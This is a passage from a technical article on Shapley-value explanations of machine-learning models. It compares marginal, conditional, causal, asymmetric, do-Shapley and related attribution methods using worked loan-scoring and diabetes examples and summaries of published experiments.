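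Accumulated local effects plots, which Zhao compares with partial dependence plots, use smaller changes in the input. At each value of an input, they take the average slope of the output among people who have about that value, then add up the slopes along the axis. If the bank's score were income times savings, the partial dependence plot for income would be flat, because savings average zero across all applicants. But applicants with income i have average savings of 0.5 i, so their average slope is 0.5 i, and the accumulated plot would be the curve 0.25 i². The accumulated plot avoids most unrealistic combinations of inputs, but it still leaves out how savings respond to income.

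Conditional Shapley values avoid them as well, but Kumar and colleagues find problems with this method too. Calculating the values exactly requires a separate distribution for every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The shares also depend on which features the analyst includes. If the bank stores savings in two identical columns, the applicant's score is still 5, but the conditional share of income falls from 1.5 to 1, and each savings column gets 2. If the score ignores the second column, the marginal values remain 1 for income and 4 for savings, with 0 for the copy.

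### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither marginal nor conditional values are better in general. Marginal values are true to the model because they credit only the inputs it uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they spread credit across features that carry the same information.

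Their example of the first purpose is a model of loan defaults trained on data from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed because the risk measure was linear in the features, so a feature's marginal value equaled the change from setting it to the average. The test also held all other features fixed at each step, which a real applicant often could not do.

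For the second purpose, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional rather than marginal values identified more of the 40 causal genes, because a causal gene could get credit even when the model used a correlated gene instead. A researcher choosing genes for further experiments would want a ranking that finds more of the causes.

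Chen and colleagues also trained a different model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Its marginal values recovered the true causes about as well as the conditional values had. Fitting this model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

The simulation also made the task easier for both methods, because all 40 causes were among the measured genes. Neither version could reveal the role of tenure in the bank's score, because tenure is not recorded. An explanation that is true to the data reflects the data's correlations, which may or may not be causal.

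Conditional values can also help check for proxies. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Conditional values still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index because it correlates with the features in the model. An auditor could look for indirect reliance on a forbidden feature in the same way, although Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find proxies.

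The two versions agree when features are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent factors. The bank could replace savings with U₂, the part of savings that income does not predict, which turns the score into 1.5 I + 2 U₂. The applicant has U₂ = 1, so income gets a share of 3 and U₂ gets 2. But independence alone does not determine which rewriting to use. The bank could equally keep savings and replace income with the part that savings do not predict, and savings would then get the full 5.

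### What to report

Current papers differ on which version is standard practice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the widely used method for models built from decision trees, default to the marginal one. A reader who sees only the term "Shapley value" therefore cannot tell whether the applicant's income contributed 1 or 1.5.

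*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for authors, but notes that it is not an agreed standard. Under the checklist, authors should state, among other things, how they filled in unknown features, which population they used for comparison, and which known weaknesses apply. The population matters because contributions are relative to its average. If the comparison group's savings averaged 1 instead of 0, the applicant's savings would have a marginal value of 2 instead of 4.

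The checklist includes a completed example for a credit-risk model. The example lists the marginal version, a comparison sample of 1,000 training records, and a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Income and savings in the loan example are just as strongly correlated. For tabular data, the survey recommends marginal values by default, and a discussion of conditional values where the correlation is structural, such as when one column is calculated from another.

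Authors who use conditional values also have to explain how they estimated the conditional distribution, which is usually unknown. The uncertainty in the resulting estimates is hard to quantify. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, shapr and xplainfi, two current packages for estimating conditional importance, do not provide confidence intervals with established guarantees.

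The SHAP software adds to the confusion by calling its marginal option "interventional". The term is accurate for changing the income value entered into the model, but not for changing an applicant's real income.

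## Letting a change in one feature alter the others

When an applicant's real income rises, savings usually rise too. Marginal Shapley values leave out this response. Conditional Shapley values include it, but they also include an effect of savings on income, which the loan graph doesn't contain. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the causal graph of the features to include only the responses that would occur.

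Causal Shapley values use the same Shapley formula with a different value function:

v(K) = E[f(X) | do(X_K = x_K)].

To compute it, we set the features in K to the applicant's values, let the features downstream of them respond, and average the outputs. Features that are not downstream keep their usual distribution. For the applicant with income and savings of 2, the four values are:

- Nothing set: the average score is 0.
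- Income set to 2: savings average 1, so the average score is 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3.
- Savings set to 2: income still averages 0, because savings don't affect income, so the average score is 2 × 2 = 4.
- Both set: the score is 5.

Income adds 3 if it comes first and 5 − 4 = 1 if it comes second, an average of 2. Savings add 4 if they come first and 5 − 3 = 2 if they come second, an average of 3. The conditional calculation differs only in the third value, which is 5 instead of 4 because high savings are evidence of a high income. Setting savings to 2 provides no such evidence.

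Each step in calculating a causal Shapley value gives the total effect of a feature on the prediction, but the average of the steps does not, although Heskes and colleagues describe the values as explaining that effect. If the applicant's income had been average and savings had responded, the score would have been 3 points lower. The causal Shapley value is only 2 points because in one of the two orders savings are already set to 2 and can't respond to income.

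### Direct and indirect effects

Each contribution has two parts, a direct effect and an indirect effect. Suppose the features in K are already set and income comes next. The direct effect is the change in the average score when we enter the applicant's income into the model and leave the distribution of the remaining features as it was. The indirect effect is the further change when we also let that distribution change in response to the income.

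If income comes first, its direct effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Average savings then rise from 0 to 1, which adds an indirect effect of 2. If income comes second, its direct effect is again 1 and its indirect effect is 0. Averaging over the two orders gives income a share of 2, half direct and half indirect. The savings share of 3 is entirely direct.

The same split shows why the conditional values are wrong as a causal account. Savings gets a value of 3.5, of which 0.5 is an "indirect effect" through income, although no arrow leads from savings to income.

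The direct part is also useful to an engineer because it is zero for any feature the model ignores. If the bank's score were just 2 S, income would still have a causal Shapley value of 1, but all of it would be indirect.

Four ways of dividing the applicant's 5 points now stand side by side. In the last one, income always comes before savings.

| Version | Income | Savings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
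| Marginal | 1 | 4 | What does each number entered into the model add to the score? |
| Conditional | 1.5 | 3.5 | How much does learning each value change the score we expect? |
| Causal | 2 | 3 | How much does setting each feature change the score, averaged over both orders? |
| Root cause first | 3 | 2 | How much comes from income and everything it brings about, and how much do savings add beyond that? |

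### One dataset, four causal graphs

The choice of graph matters as much as the choice of version. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures for two correlated features, which they call the chain, the fork, the confounder and the cycle. All four produce the same distribution of data, but when applied to the bank's score for the same applicant, they give four different pairs of causal Shapley values.

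| Structure | Relation between income and savings | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Income raises savings | 2 | 3 |
| Fork | Savings raise income, for example through investment returns | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Confounder | A common cause raises both | 1 | 4 |
| Cycle | Each raises the other | 1.5 | 3.5 |

In every row, the marginal values would be 1 and 4, and the conditional values would be 1.5 and 3.5. The causal values therefore match the marginal ones when the features correlate only because of a common cause, and the conditional ones when the features influence each other.

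In the original comparison, the model uses only the second feature. In the chain, season affects temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals from temperature. In the fork, the model predicts hotel occupancy from season, and temperature depends on season. Setting the temperature would not change the season, so temperature should get no credit for the prediction. Obesity and sleep apnoea, as predictors of hours of sleep, illustrate the other two structures. They may share a genetic cause, or each may make the other worse.

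Heskes and colleagues then trained a model on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both about 13 degrees Celsius. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, so the two explanations were nearly identical, even though 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Causal values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature and explained the two days differently, while root-cause-first values put most of the weight on season.

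Heskes and colleagues defend the causal version with norm theory, a psychological account on which people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal. Whether a temperature is normal depends on the time of year, and marginal values do not reflect this. But they also cite evidence that people tend to credit the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours the root-cause-first version. They tested neither version on users and call for studies that would.

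### Putting causes before their effects

Root-cause-first values come from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019). Ordinary Shapley values follow a symmetry rule, which gives equal shares to two features that always add the same amount. If one feature fully determines another, they carry the same information and split the credit evenly. Frye and colleagues argue that one might want all of it to go to the cause. They keep the conditional value function but drop the symmetry rule, averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. The shares still add up to the difference between the output and its average.

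If effects instead come before causes, the explanation favours immediate causes, and the loan applicant's shares become 0 for income and 5 for savings.

The method can use whatever causal knowledge is available, even a single known cause. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, in the ordering. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one. Sex predicts much of what the model uses, including marital status, occupation and working hours, and placing it before those features means that this shared information is attributed to sex.

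The conditional value function misassigns credit when a hidden common cause links the features. In the confounder row of the table above, neither feature causes the other, so both orders remain and the asymmetric values are 1.5 and 3.5. Income gets credit for savings that it didn't produce. Heskes and colleagues point out that one can restrict the orders and also use the do-operator, which here gives the correct values of 1 and 4.

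Restricting the orders has its own drawback, which Heskes and colleagues show with XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose the features are independent and each is true half of the time, so the average output is 1/2. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 1/2, and knowing both determines the output. When the output is 1, whichever feature comes second therefore gets the whole difference of 1/2, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4.

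Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second changes neither the data nor the model, since the first feature still has no actual influence on the second. But the arrow leaves only one possible order of the features, so the asymmetric shares change to 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

This jump appears when features interact, as they often do in the complex models that most need explaining. A linear score like the bank's would not show it, because unrelated features add the same amount in either order. Heskes and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values may be better when causes follow a clear order in time, but that symmetric causal values are much less sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

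### Credit for arrows

Any division among features has to decide who gets the credit when income acts through savings. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, avoid the decision by giving credit to the arrows of the graph. For the loan applicant, compared with an average one, the credits are:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Income → savings | 2 |
| Other influences on savings (U₂) → savings | 2 |
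| Income → score | 1 |
| Savings → score | 4 |

The credit flowing into savings, 2 + 2, equals the credit flowing out. A line drawn through the graph just before the score cuts the arrows worth 1 and 4, which are the marginal values. A line drawn just after income and U₂ cuts arrows carrying 3 points from income and 2 from U₂, which are the root-cause-first values. Wang and colleagues call such a line an explanation boundary, because everything beyond it counts as the model. On this view, the competing versions explain different "models" with the same output.

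Shapley Flow starts with every arrow carrying the value from a comparison case. It then follows one path at a time from the sources to the output, updates the arrows along it to the actual values, and credits the change in output to every arrow on that path. In a model with interactions, an arrow's credit depends on which others have already been updated, so the method averages over different orders of the paths.

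Wang and colleagues tested this on linear models, where the correct direct and indirect effects follow from the coefficients. Shapley Flow had no errors, marginal values were correct only for direct effects, and conditional and asymmetric values had errors in both. The test measures the method's consistency more than its practical value, because the correct answers came from the same graphs that were given to Shapley Flow.

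Wang and colleagues give a more telling example, in which a model predicted survival using data from a nutrition survey of 9,932 people. In the data, older people died earlier. Yet when a 40-year-old was compared with a 35-year-old, conditional values made age look protective. The 40-year-old's serum magnesium level was typical of someone older, so the predicted risk fell when the actual age was added after the magnesium level. The marginal, asymmetric and Shapley Flow results did not have this reversal. But Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues call the one they drew for the survey an oversimplification.

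Credits for arrows also can't simply be added up to give credits for features. Adding up the arrows that leave each feature gives income 3 and savings 4, a total of 7 for a score difference of 5. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object to this double counting. They also object to causal Shapley values, because setting savings to 2 gives savings credit for the part that came from income. Income accounts for one of the applicant's 2 units of savings, and each unit is worth 2 points of the score, yet causal Shapley values give savings 3 points.

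Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, also gives credit to arrows but adds them in causal order, so the arrow from savings to the score gets credit only for what income did not already contribute. For the loan applicant, this again gives 3 and 2. DAG-SHAP differs from asymmetric values when features interact, because income's direct arrow can come after the savings arrow and share credit for their joint effect.

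Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case in which the second feature is the first plus noise, and the output is the larger of the two. They report shares for the first and second features of 3/4 and 5/4 with causal Shapley values, and 3/2 and 1/2 with DAG-SHAP, and argue that the first feature deserves the larger share. But their calculation starts from an output of zero and then replaces the unknown noise with its average of 1/2. If population averages are used throughout, causal Shapley values give 1/4 and 3/4, and DAG-SHAP gives 1/2 each. The equal split is sensible, since the first feature and the noise are equally far above their averages, but it doesn't give the first feature the larger share.

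### The algorithm alone, or the algorithm in the world

Heskes and colleagues start from the same expression as Janzing and colleagues, E[f(X) | do(X_K = x_K)], but the two groups disagree about what the intervention sets. Janzing and colleagues take it to set the number entered into the model, which leads to marginal values. Heskes and colleagues choose not to separate the real feature from the input, so an intervention on income changes the income itself, and savings change in response.

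Janzing's position has the advantage of not requiring a graph, which could be drawn wrongly. Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values contain only direct effects, so a root cause such as a genetic marker can receive no credit when it works through other features. Wang and colleagues make the same point with a model that predicts whether pavement is slippery from season, rain, a sprinkler and wetness. If the model uses only the sprinkler and the wetness directly, marginal values give season no credit, even though a change of season would change the prediction.

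This objection holds only if the reader wants to know about changes in the world. It would not matter to a loan officer who suspects a typing error in the income field, so the dispute is more about whom the explanation is for than about mathematics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley methods. The loan example supports this, because income has the larger share under one version and savings under another.

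Even the wider explanation accounts only for the score, not for repayment. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example with a chain X → M → Y, in which a model predicts M from its cause X and its effect Y, weighting them equally. For a case whose prediction is 0.5 above average, causal Shapley values give 0.375 to X and 0.125 to Y. Y's share is correct for the prediction, which depends on Y, but changing Y would not change M.

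### Working from a partial causal order

Few people can supply a full causal graph for dozens of features, so Heskes and colleagues ask for less. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group with more than one feature, the user also states whether the features correlate because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. For the bike rentals, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The researchers attributed the correlation between the two season variables to a common cause and treated the weather variables as influencing one another.

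To estimate v(K), the algorithm goes through the groups in order and fills in each feature not in K with a random draw. Each draw depends on the values in earlier groups. It also depends on the values set for features in K in the same group if the group's features influence one another, but not if they are confounded. The algorithm then computes the model's output for the completed case, repeats the process many times, and averages the outputs.

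For the bank, with income first in the order and savings second, this reproduces the values of 3 and 4 calculated above.

The method assumes that no hidden common cause connects one group with another. The loan example satisfies this, because tenure affects savings only through income. If people with long tenure also saved more for some other reason, savings would rise with income by more than income itself causes, and the algorithm would overestimate income's effect.

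Users can run both methods in *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python. They enter the causal order, say where confounding exists, and choose whether to restrict the orders of the features. All three settings are off by default, which gives conditional values. According to Heskes and colleagues, causal values take no more computation than conditional ones. Both can take much more than marginal values because they require sampling from conditional distributions.

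Restricting the orders can even save time. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) study data in which one feature is the parent of all the others, which are otherwise independent. Computing exact conditional Shapley values for such data is intractable even for trivial models, but computing asymmetric values is feasible for simple models such as decision trees. Many permitted orders also place the same features before a given one, and each such group of orders needs only one calculation. For larger graphs, Companeetz and colleagues draw permitted orders at random and average over the sample.

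Some researchers also use an algorithm to infer the causal graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this, then reweights the Shapley values by the estimated strength of the causal links. Others try several graphs. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* cites a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in which Banerjee and co-authors used three plausible partial graphs. Comparing the results shows which conclusions depend on a doubtful arrow.

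### Does a model still depend on a feature it no longer receives?

Suppose the bank wants to stop income from influencing its decisions, so it deletes the income column and retrains the model. The best score from savings alone is 2.5 S, because savings now also serve as a proxy for what income indicated about tenure. Income is no longer an input, so its marginal Shapley value is zero. But an extra unit of income still raises savings by 0.5 and therefore the score by 1.25. Before the deletion it raised the score by 1.5, so 83 per cent of income's influence remains.

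*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) measures how much a removed feature still influences a model's output. For each person in a test set, it assigns the feature two different values, recalculates everything downstream, and compares the model's two outputs. It keeps each person's own noise fixed, as in the three-step counterfactual procedure. If the loan applicant's income had been 0 instead of 2, savings would have been 1, and the new score would have fallen from 5 to 2.5. The average size of this change across people is the measure of remaining influence. Causal Shapley values assign part of the total effect to the mediators, but *CAFÉ* captures all of it because it doesn't divide credit among features.

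Mazhar and Galhotra evaluated CAFÉ on two simulated networks, one about car insurance and one about patient monitoring, where they could calculate a feature's true influence. They used four methods of removing a feature to produce 60 models per network, all of which still depended on that feature. CAFÉ detected the dependence in every model and raised no false alarms on 15 control models that used neither the feature nor anything affected by it. After simple retraining without the feature's column, 84 per cent of its influence remained in the first network and 93 per cent in the second. SHAP and three other checks that change only the feature's own input measured zero influence in all of these retrained models.

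Mazhar and Galhotra applied CAFÉ to real census data, giving it only a rough order of the variables. It estimated that 32 per cent of education's influence on predicted income remained after the education column was deleted. For sex the figure was 94 per cent, largely because another column recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife.

These percentages depend on the assumed order and on the fitted relations between variables, and nobody knows the true figures for the census data. The zero result is more secure because a model that uses neither the removed feature nor anything the graph places downstream of it gives both versions of each person the same output, however badly the relations fit. A missing arrow in the graph can therefore hide real influence, while an unnecessary one can cause a false alarm.

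## When the question is about the real outcome, not the model's output

As the loan example showed, a raise of one unit increases the score by 1.5 but real repayment by only 1.0. A reader cannot learn of this gap from an explanation of the score, even if the explanation is faithful and the score is the best possible. Someone who mistakes the score for repayment overestimates the effect of a raise here, and in other cases can get the direction of an effect wrong.

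### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their invented population, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and blood glucose follows the equation

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for everyone else. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated.

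The best prediction from both measurements is

P(diabetes) = σ(0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109.3)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula subtracts breakfast's contribution from the glucose reading. A glucose of 135 means a 66 per cent chance of diabetes after an average breakfast, but only a 0.3 per cent chance after a breakfast with 100 units of carbohydrates, which is enough to explain most of the high reading.

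For a patient with a glucose of 135 and a carbohydrate intake of 100, the probabilities are:

| Known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Carbohydrates | 15% |
| Glucose | 36.9% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Breakfast doesn't change the prediction if it is revealed first and lowers it by 36.6 percentage points if it is revealed second, so its conditional Shapley value is the average of the two, −18.3 points. The value for glucose is +3.6 points. Both values describe the predictor correctly, but a doctor who took them as facts about diabetes would conclude that a large breakfast protects against it.

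The negative value arises because glucose is a collider, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes. Among patients with the same high glucose, those who ate little are more likely to have diabetes, because something other than breakfast must have raised their reading. Collider bias is a correlation created in this way, by holding a collider fixed. Statisticians call carbohydrate intake a suppressor here because it does not predict diabetes by itself but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Martin and Haufe treat collider bias and suppression as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

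Using a different method to explain the output does not solve the problem, because the predictor itself subtracts the effect of breakfast. Martin and Haufe also computed causal Shapley values, which account for the effect of breakfast on glucose, and large breakfasts still received negative values.

Looking at each feature alone would avoid collider bias, because carbohydrate intake alone leaves the probability at 15 per cent. But it would assign no importance to features that matter only in combination, such as the two inputs of the XOR function.

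### Setting the context instead of observing it

The method that Martin and Haufe propose, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), keeps the combinations but treats the feature under study differently from the others. The contribution of feature i in the context of a set K is

E[outcome | xᵢ, do(X_K = x_K)] − E[outcome | do(X_K = x_K)],

averaged over all contexts with the usual Shapley weights. Feature i is observed, while the context features are set from outside.

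Suppose someone set the patient's glucose to 135, perhaps with an infusion. The reading would then not be evidence about diabetes, so the probability would stay at 15 per cent, and learning about breakfast would not change it. Breakfast therefore gets zero in both orders. Glucose keeps its 3.6 points because its only context is breakfast, which nothing in the example affects, so setting breakfast gives the same result as observing it.

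Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a value of zero in every context if the causal graph implies that it is unrelated to the outcome. However, the values no longer add up to the difference from the average. This patient's probability is 14.7 points below average, but the two cc-Shapley values sum to +3.6.

The credit for glucose is not a causal effect either, since lowering a patient's glucose would not remove the diabetes in this model. cc-Shapley measures what a feature indicates about the outcome, excluding correlations that come only from holding colliders fixed. This helps with diagnosis, but a doctor cannot use it to decide what to treat.

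In a second invented example, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both diabetes and body mass index raise two blood-sugar measurements. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, because the two measurements are colliders. With cc-Shapley, a high body mass index increased the predicted risk, as it should.

Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear models with eight features and studied how one feature's coefficient changed when they took a second feature into account. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while setting it barely changed the coefficient. They inferred the causal graphs from the simulated data with an algorithm suited to such models.

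Their real data came from Sachs and co-authors' 2005 study of protein concentrations in cells. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from the levels of seven others. When the protein PKC was considered alone, high levels of it went with slightly more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relation. For another protein, Jnk, all three measures behaved similarly.

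The protein results show that the choice of method matters outside invented examples, but they don't show that the cc-Shapley values are correct. No one knows the true importance of each protein, and Martin and Haufe computed both sets of values on samples from a causal model they had fitted to the data using a published graph. Cc-Shapley also needs two fitted models for every feature in every context, which limits it to small problems unless someone finds a good approximation.

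### Shares of the real outcome

A bank that wants to increase repayment needs to know what causes it. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, define do-Shapley values for such questions. They use the Shapley formula with

v(K) = E[outcome | do(X_K = x_K)],

the average outcome if someone set the features in K to this person's values. Causal Shapley values have the same form but use the model's output. The difference matters in practice because anyone can enter new inputs into a model and read off its output, whereas nobody can do this with real borrowers.

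For the applicant with income and savings of 2, the four values are:

- Nothing set: average repayment is 0.
- Income set to 2: savings average 1 and tenure still averages 0, so average repayment is 2.
- Savings set to 2: average repayment is 4.
- Both set: average repayment is again 4, because income affects repayment only through savings.

Income adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is 1. Savings add 4 if they come first and 2 if they come second, so their share is 3. The shares total 4, but the bank predicts a repayment of 5. The remaining 1 is due to confounding by job tenure, which averages 1 among people with an income of 2 but would not change if an intervention set their income.

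The cc-Shapley formula would give income 2 and savings 3.5 because it also counts what each feature indicates about tenure. (Martin and Haufe's theory assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so the loan example strictly falls outside it.)

Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only measure that meets four requirements:

- The shares add up to the effect of setting all the features.
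- A feature that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- Two features with the same effect in every context get equal shares.
- The shares of any group of features approximate the effect of setting that group.

A feature's share can be a rough approximation of the effect of changing that feature alone. The applicant's shares are 1 for income and 3 for savings, but setting income alone would raise average repayment by 2, and setting savings alone would raise it by 4. A bank planning to change a single feature should therefore use the effect of that change rather than the feature's share.

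In the breakfast example, do-Shapley values are zero for both carbohydrates and glucose because neither causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe consider this a drawback, since glucose is clearly relevant to a diagnosis. But zero is the correct answer for someone who wants to prevent diabetes, so the choice between the two methods depends on whether the user wants to recognise the outcome or change it.

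### Computing do-Shapley values from records

Each v(K) is the result of an intervention, and usually nobody has carried it out. With 20 features there are about a million sets K, and for each one an analyst would have to check whether the effect is identifiable, derive a formula for it and fit the models the formula requires. Jung and colleagues give a condition on the graph that guarantees identifiability for every set, but the formulas remain hard to use on large graphs.

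*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate formulas with one trained model. The user supplies the causal graph, and neural networks learn one equation per variable so that data simulated from the equations match the real records. To find v(K), the software fixes the features in K, simulates the variables downstream and averages the outcome.

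The learned equations may differ from the true ones, but every model that matches both the graph and the distribution of the data gives the same answer for an identifiable effect. In practice, a trained model only approximates that distribution. In simulations by Parafita and colleagues, models that fitted the data better generally gave more accurate do-Shapley values. Even a model that fits the data perfectly can give wrong values if its graph is wrong.

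The method also skips redundant interventions. Once the applicant's savings are set, setting income as well changes nothing, so the software can reuse the earlier result. On random graphs with up to 20 features, this made the calculation about ten times faster than evaluating every set of features from scratch. The gain was much smaller in a test with 100 features, where the time for one explanation fell from 26 minutes to 21.

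In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) list only the sets of features that lead to different results, which gives exact values whenever the list is short enough. They also prove that if the effect of each single feature is identifiable, so are the effects of all combinations, which means an analyst with 20 features needs 20 checks instead of about a million.

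The loan example passes both checks, even without tenure in the bank's records. The bank can find the effect of income with the front-door method and the effect of savings by holding income fixed. If income also had a direct effect on repayment, the first check would fail, and the bank could not calculate do-Shapley values from its records without further assumptions.

The shares describe an average outcome, not what a particular borrower repaid. If the applicant's repayment index turned out to be 7, the shares would still total 4. Parafita and colleagues show how to assign the remaining 3 to noise, but only if the noise is added to the outcome and there is no hidden confounder. The bank does not meet the second condition because tenure is unrecorded.

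### Learning to estimate effects without a graph

Often no one has a causal graph to supply. FADO, the network that Flaxman and colleagues trained, takes only a table of observations and estimates the effect of every feature at once. Its target is the feature intervention effect:

τᵢ = (E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]) / σ_Y,

where Y is the outcome, σ_Y is its standard deviation, and +1 and −1 mean one standard deviation above and below the feature's average. Before the division by σ_Y, this effect is 2.8 for income in the loan example (2.8 units of income at 1.0 each) and 4 for savings (2 units at 2 each). It is a total effect for the whole population, so it does not divide credit among features or explain an individual case.

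This definition misses some effects. If both high and low values of a feature raise the outcome equally, the difference is zero even though the feature matters. Of 149 features checked in five real datasets, three had a relationship with the outcome whose shape could cause the measure to miss it.

To train the network, Flaxman and colleagues generated random causal models and simulated a table of 512 rows from each. They knew every equation in the models, so they could calculate the true effects, and the network learned to predict these from the table alone. Training used 1.2 million tables and took about 15 hours on one graphics processor. The finished network needs no further training for a new table. Such networks are called prior-fitted networks, because the simulated examples act as prior assumptions about the world.

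The five small test worlds described earlier show what the network learned. Flaxman and colleagues created 50 versions of each with different effect sizes, and the averages were:

| Causal graph | Feature | True effect | FADO | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X | 1.33 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| X ← Z → Y | X | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| X → M → Y | X | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| X → M → Y | M | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.58 |
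| Y → X | X | 0 | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| X → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 1.64 |

The last graph is the same as in the breakfast example, with glucose as C. FADO correctly estimated almost no effect for any feature that does not cause the outcome, while regression gave its largest coefficient to the collider. But FADO underestimated every real effect, two of them by about half. The FADO paper recommends the method for ranking features and separating causes from non-causes, not for estimating effect sizes.

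They then tested it on new random models from each of the 11 families used in training, with 200 models per family and five features in each. The table shows how strongly the estimates correlated with the true effects. The baseline treats each feature's correlation with the outcome as its effect.

| Kind of causal model | FADO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random neural networks | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Linear and squared terms | 0.97 | 0.60 |
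| Linear | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| A single power of each cause | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Linear with a yes-or-no treatment | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Sums of smooth curves | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Linear, some features in two to five levels | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random neural networks with a hidden confounder | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Linear, some features split into two values | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Smooth random functions of several causes | 0.85 | 0.64 |
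| Linear with a hidden confounder | 0.74 | 0.60 |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because the test models came from the same families as the training models and because a correlation is unchanged when all the estimates are too small by the same factor. Accuracy also falls in tables with many features. A version trained on up to 64 features reached 0.82 with 15 features but only 0.36 with 64, when each variable had about 11 direct causes. It reached 0.76 with 64 features when each variable had fewer direct causes.

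Flaxman and colleagues also report that FADO came closer to the true effects than do-Shapley values in three of five families, even though the do-Shapley calculation used the true causal model. Those do-Shapley values may still have been correct, because they divide effects among features and so can differ from total effects, just as income's share of 1 differs from its effect of 2. With hidden confounders, do-Shapley values were closer than FADO (0.94 against 0.80 in linear models), because the true model includes the confounder and FADO has to infer it.

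Two earlier prior-fitted networks, Do-PFN and CausalPFN, estimate the effect of one yes-or-no treatment that the user names. Flaxman and colleagues applied them to one feature at a time, and FADO was more accurate in all eight settings. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because it made the other networks control for consequences of the treatment, which they were not built to do. On data from 124 real randomised trials, where the treatment was known, CausalPFN's estimates correlated with the trial results at 0.96, compared with 0.85 for FADO's. A company that already knows which treatment it wants to study would probably do better with CausalPFN.

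### A test on marketing data

A harder test used a real experiment in which a retailer sent a marketing email to randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. Because the customers were chosen at random, the data show the email's true effect. Flaxman and colleagues took the records of 42,613 customers and added five misleading columns: a "leak" made from the outcome plus noise, a proxy correlated with the email, and three columns of noise. The input to FADO did not indicate which column recorded the email.

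| Column | True effect | SHAP importance | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0 | 3.67 | +1.03 |
| Proxy for the email | 0 | 0.07 | +0.16 |
| Email | +0.22 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Pure noise (three columns) | 0 | 0.07 to 0.09 | −0.02 |

TreeSHAP ranked the leaked column far above everything else. The ranking is faithful to the model, which used that column to predict visits almost perfectly. But a marketer who read the ranking as a list of ways to influence visits would try to change a column that is only a copy of the result.

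FADO also gave the leak by far the largest effect, and it missed the effect of the email. Of the four kinds of column, it handled only the noise correctly. Flaxman and colleagues attribute the missed email effect to the network's tendency to underestimate.

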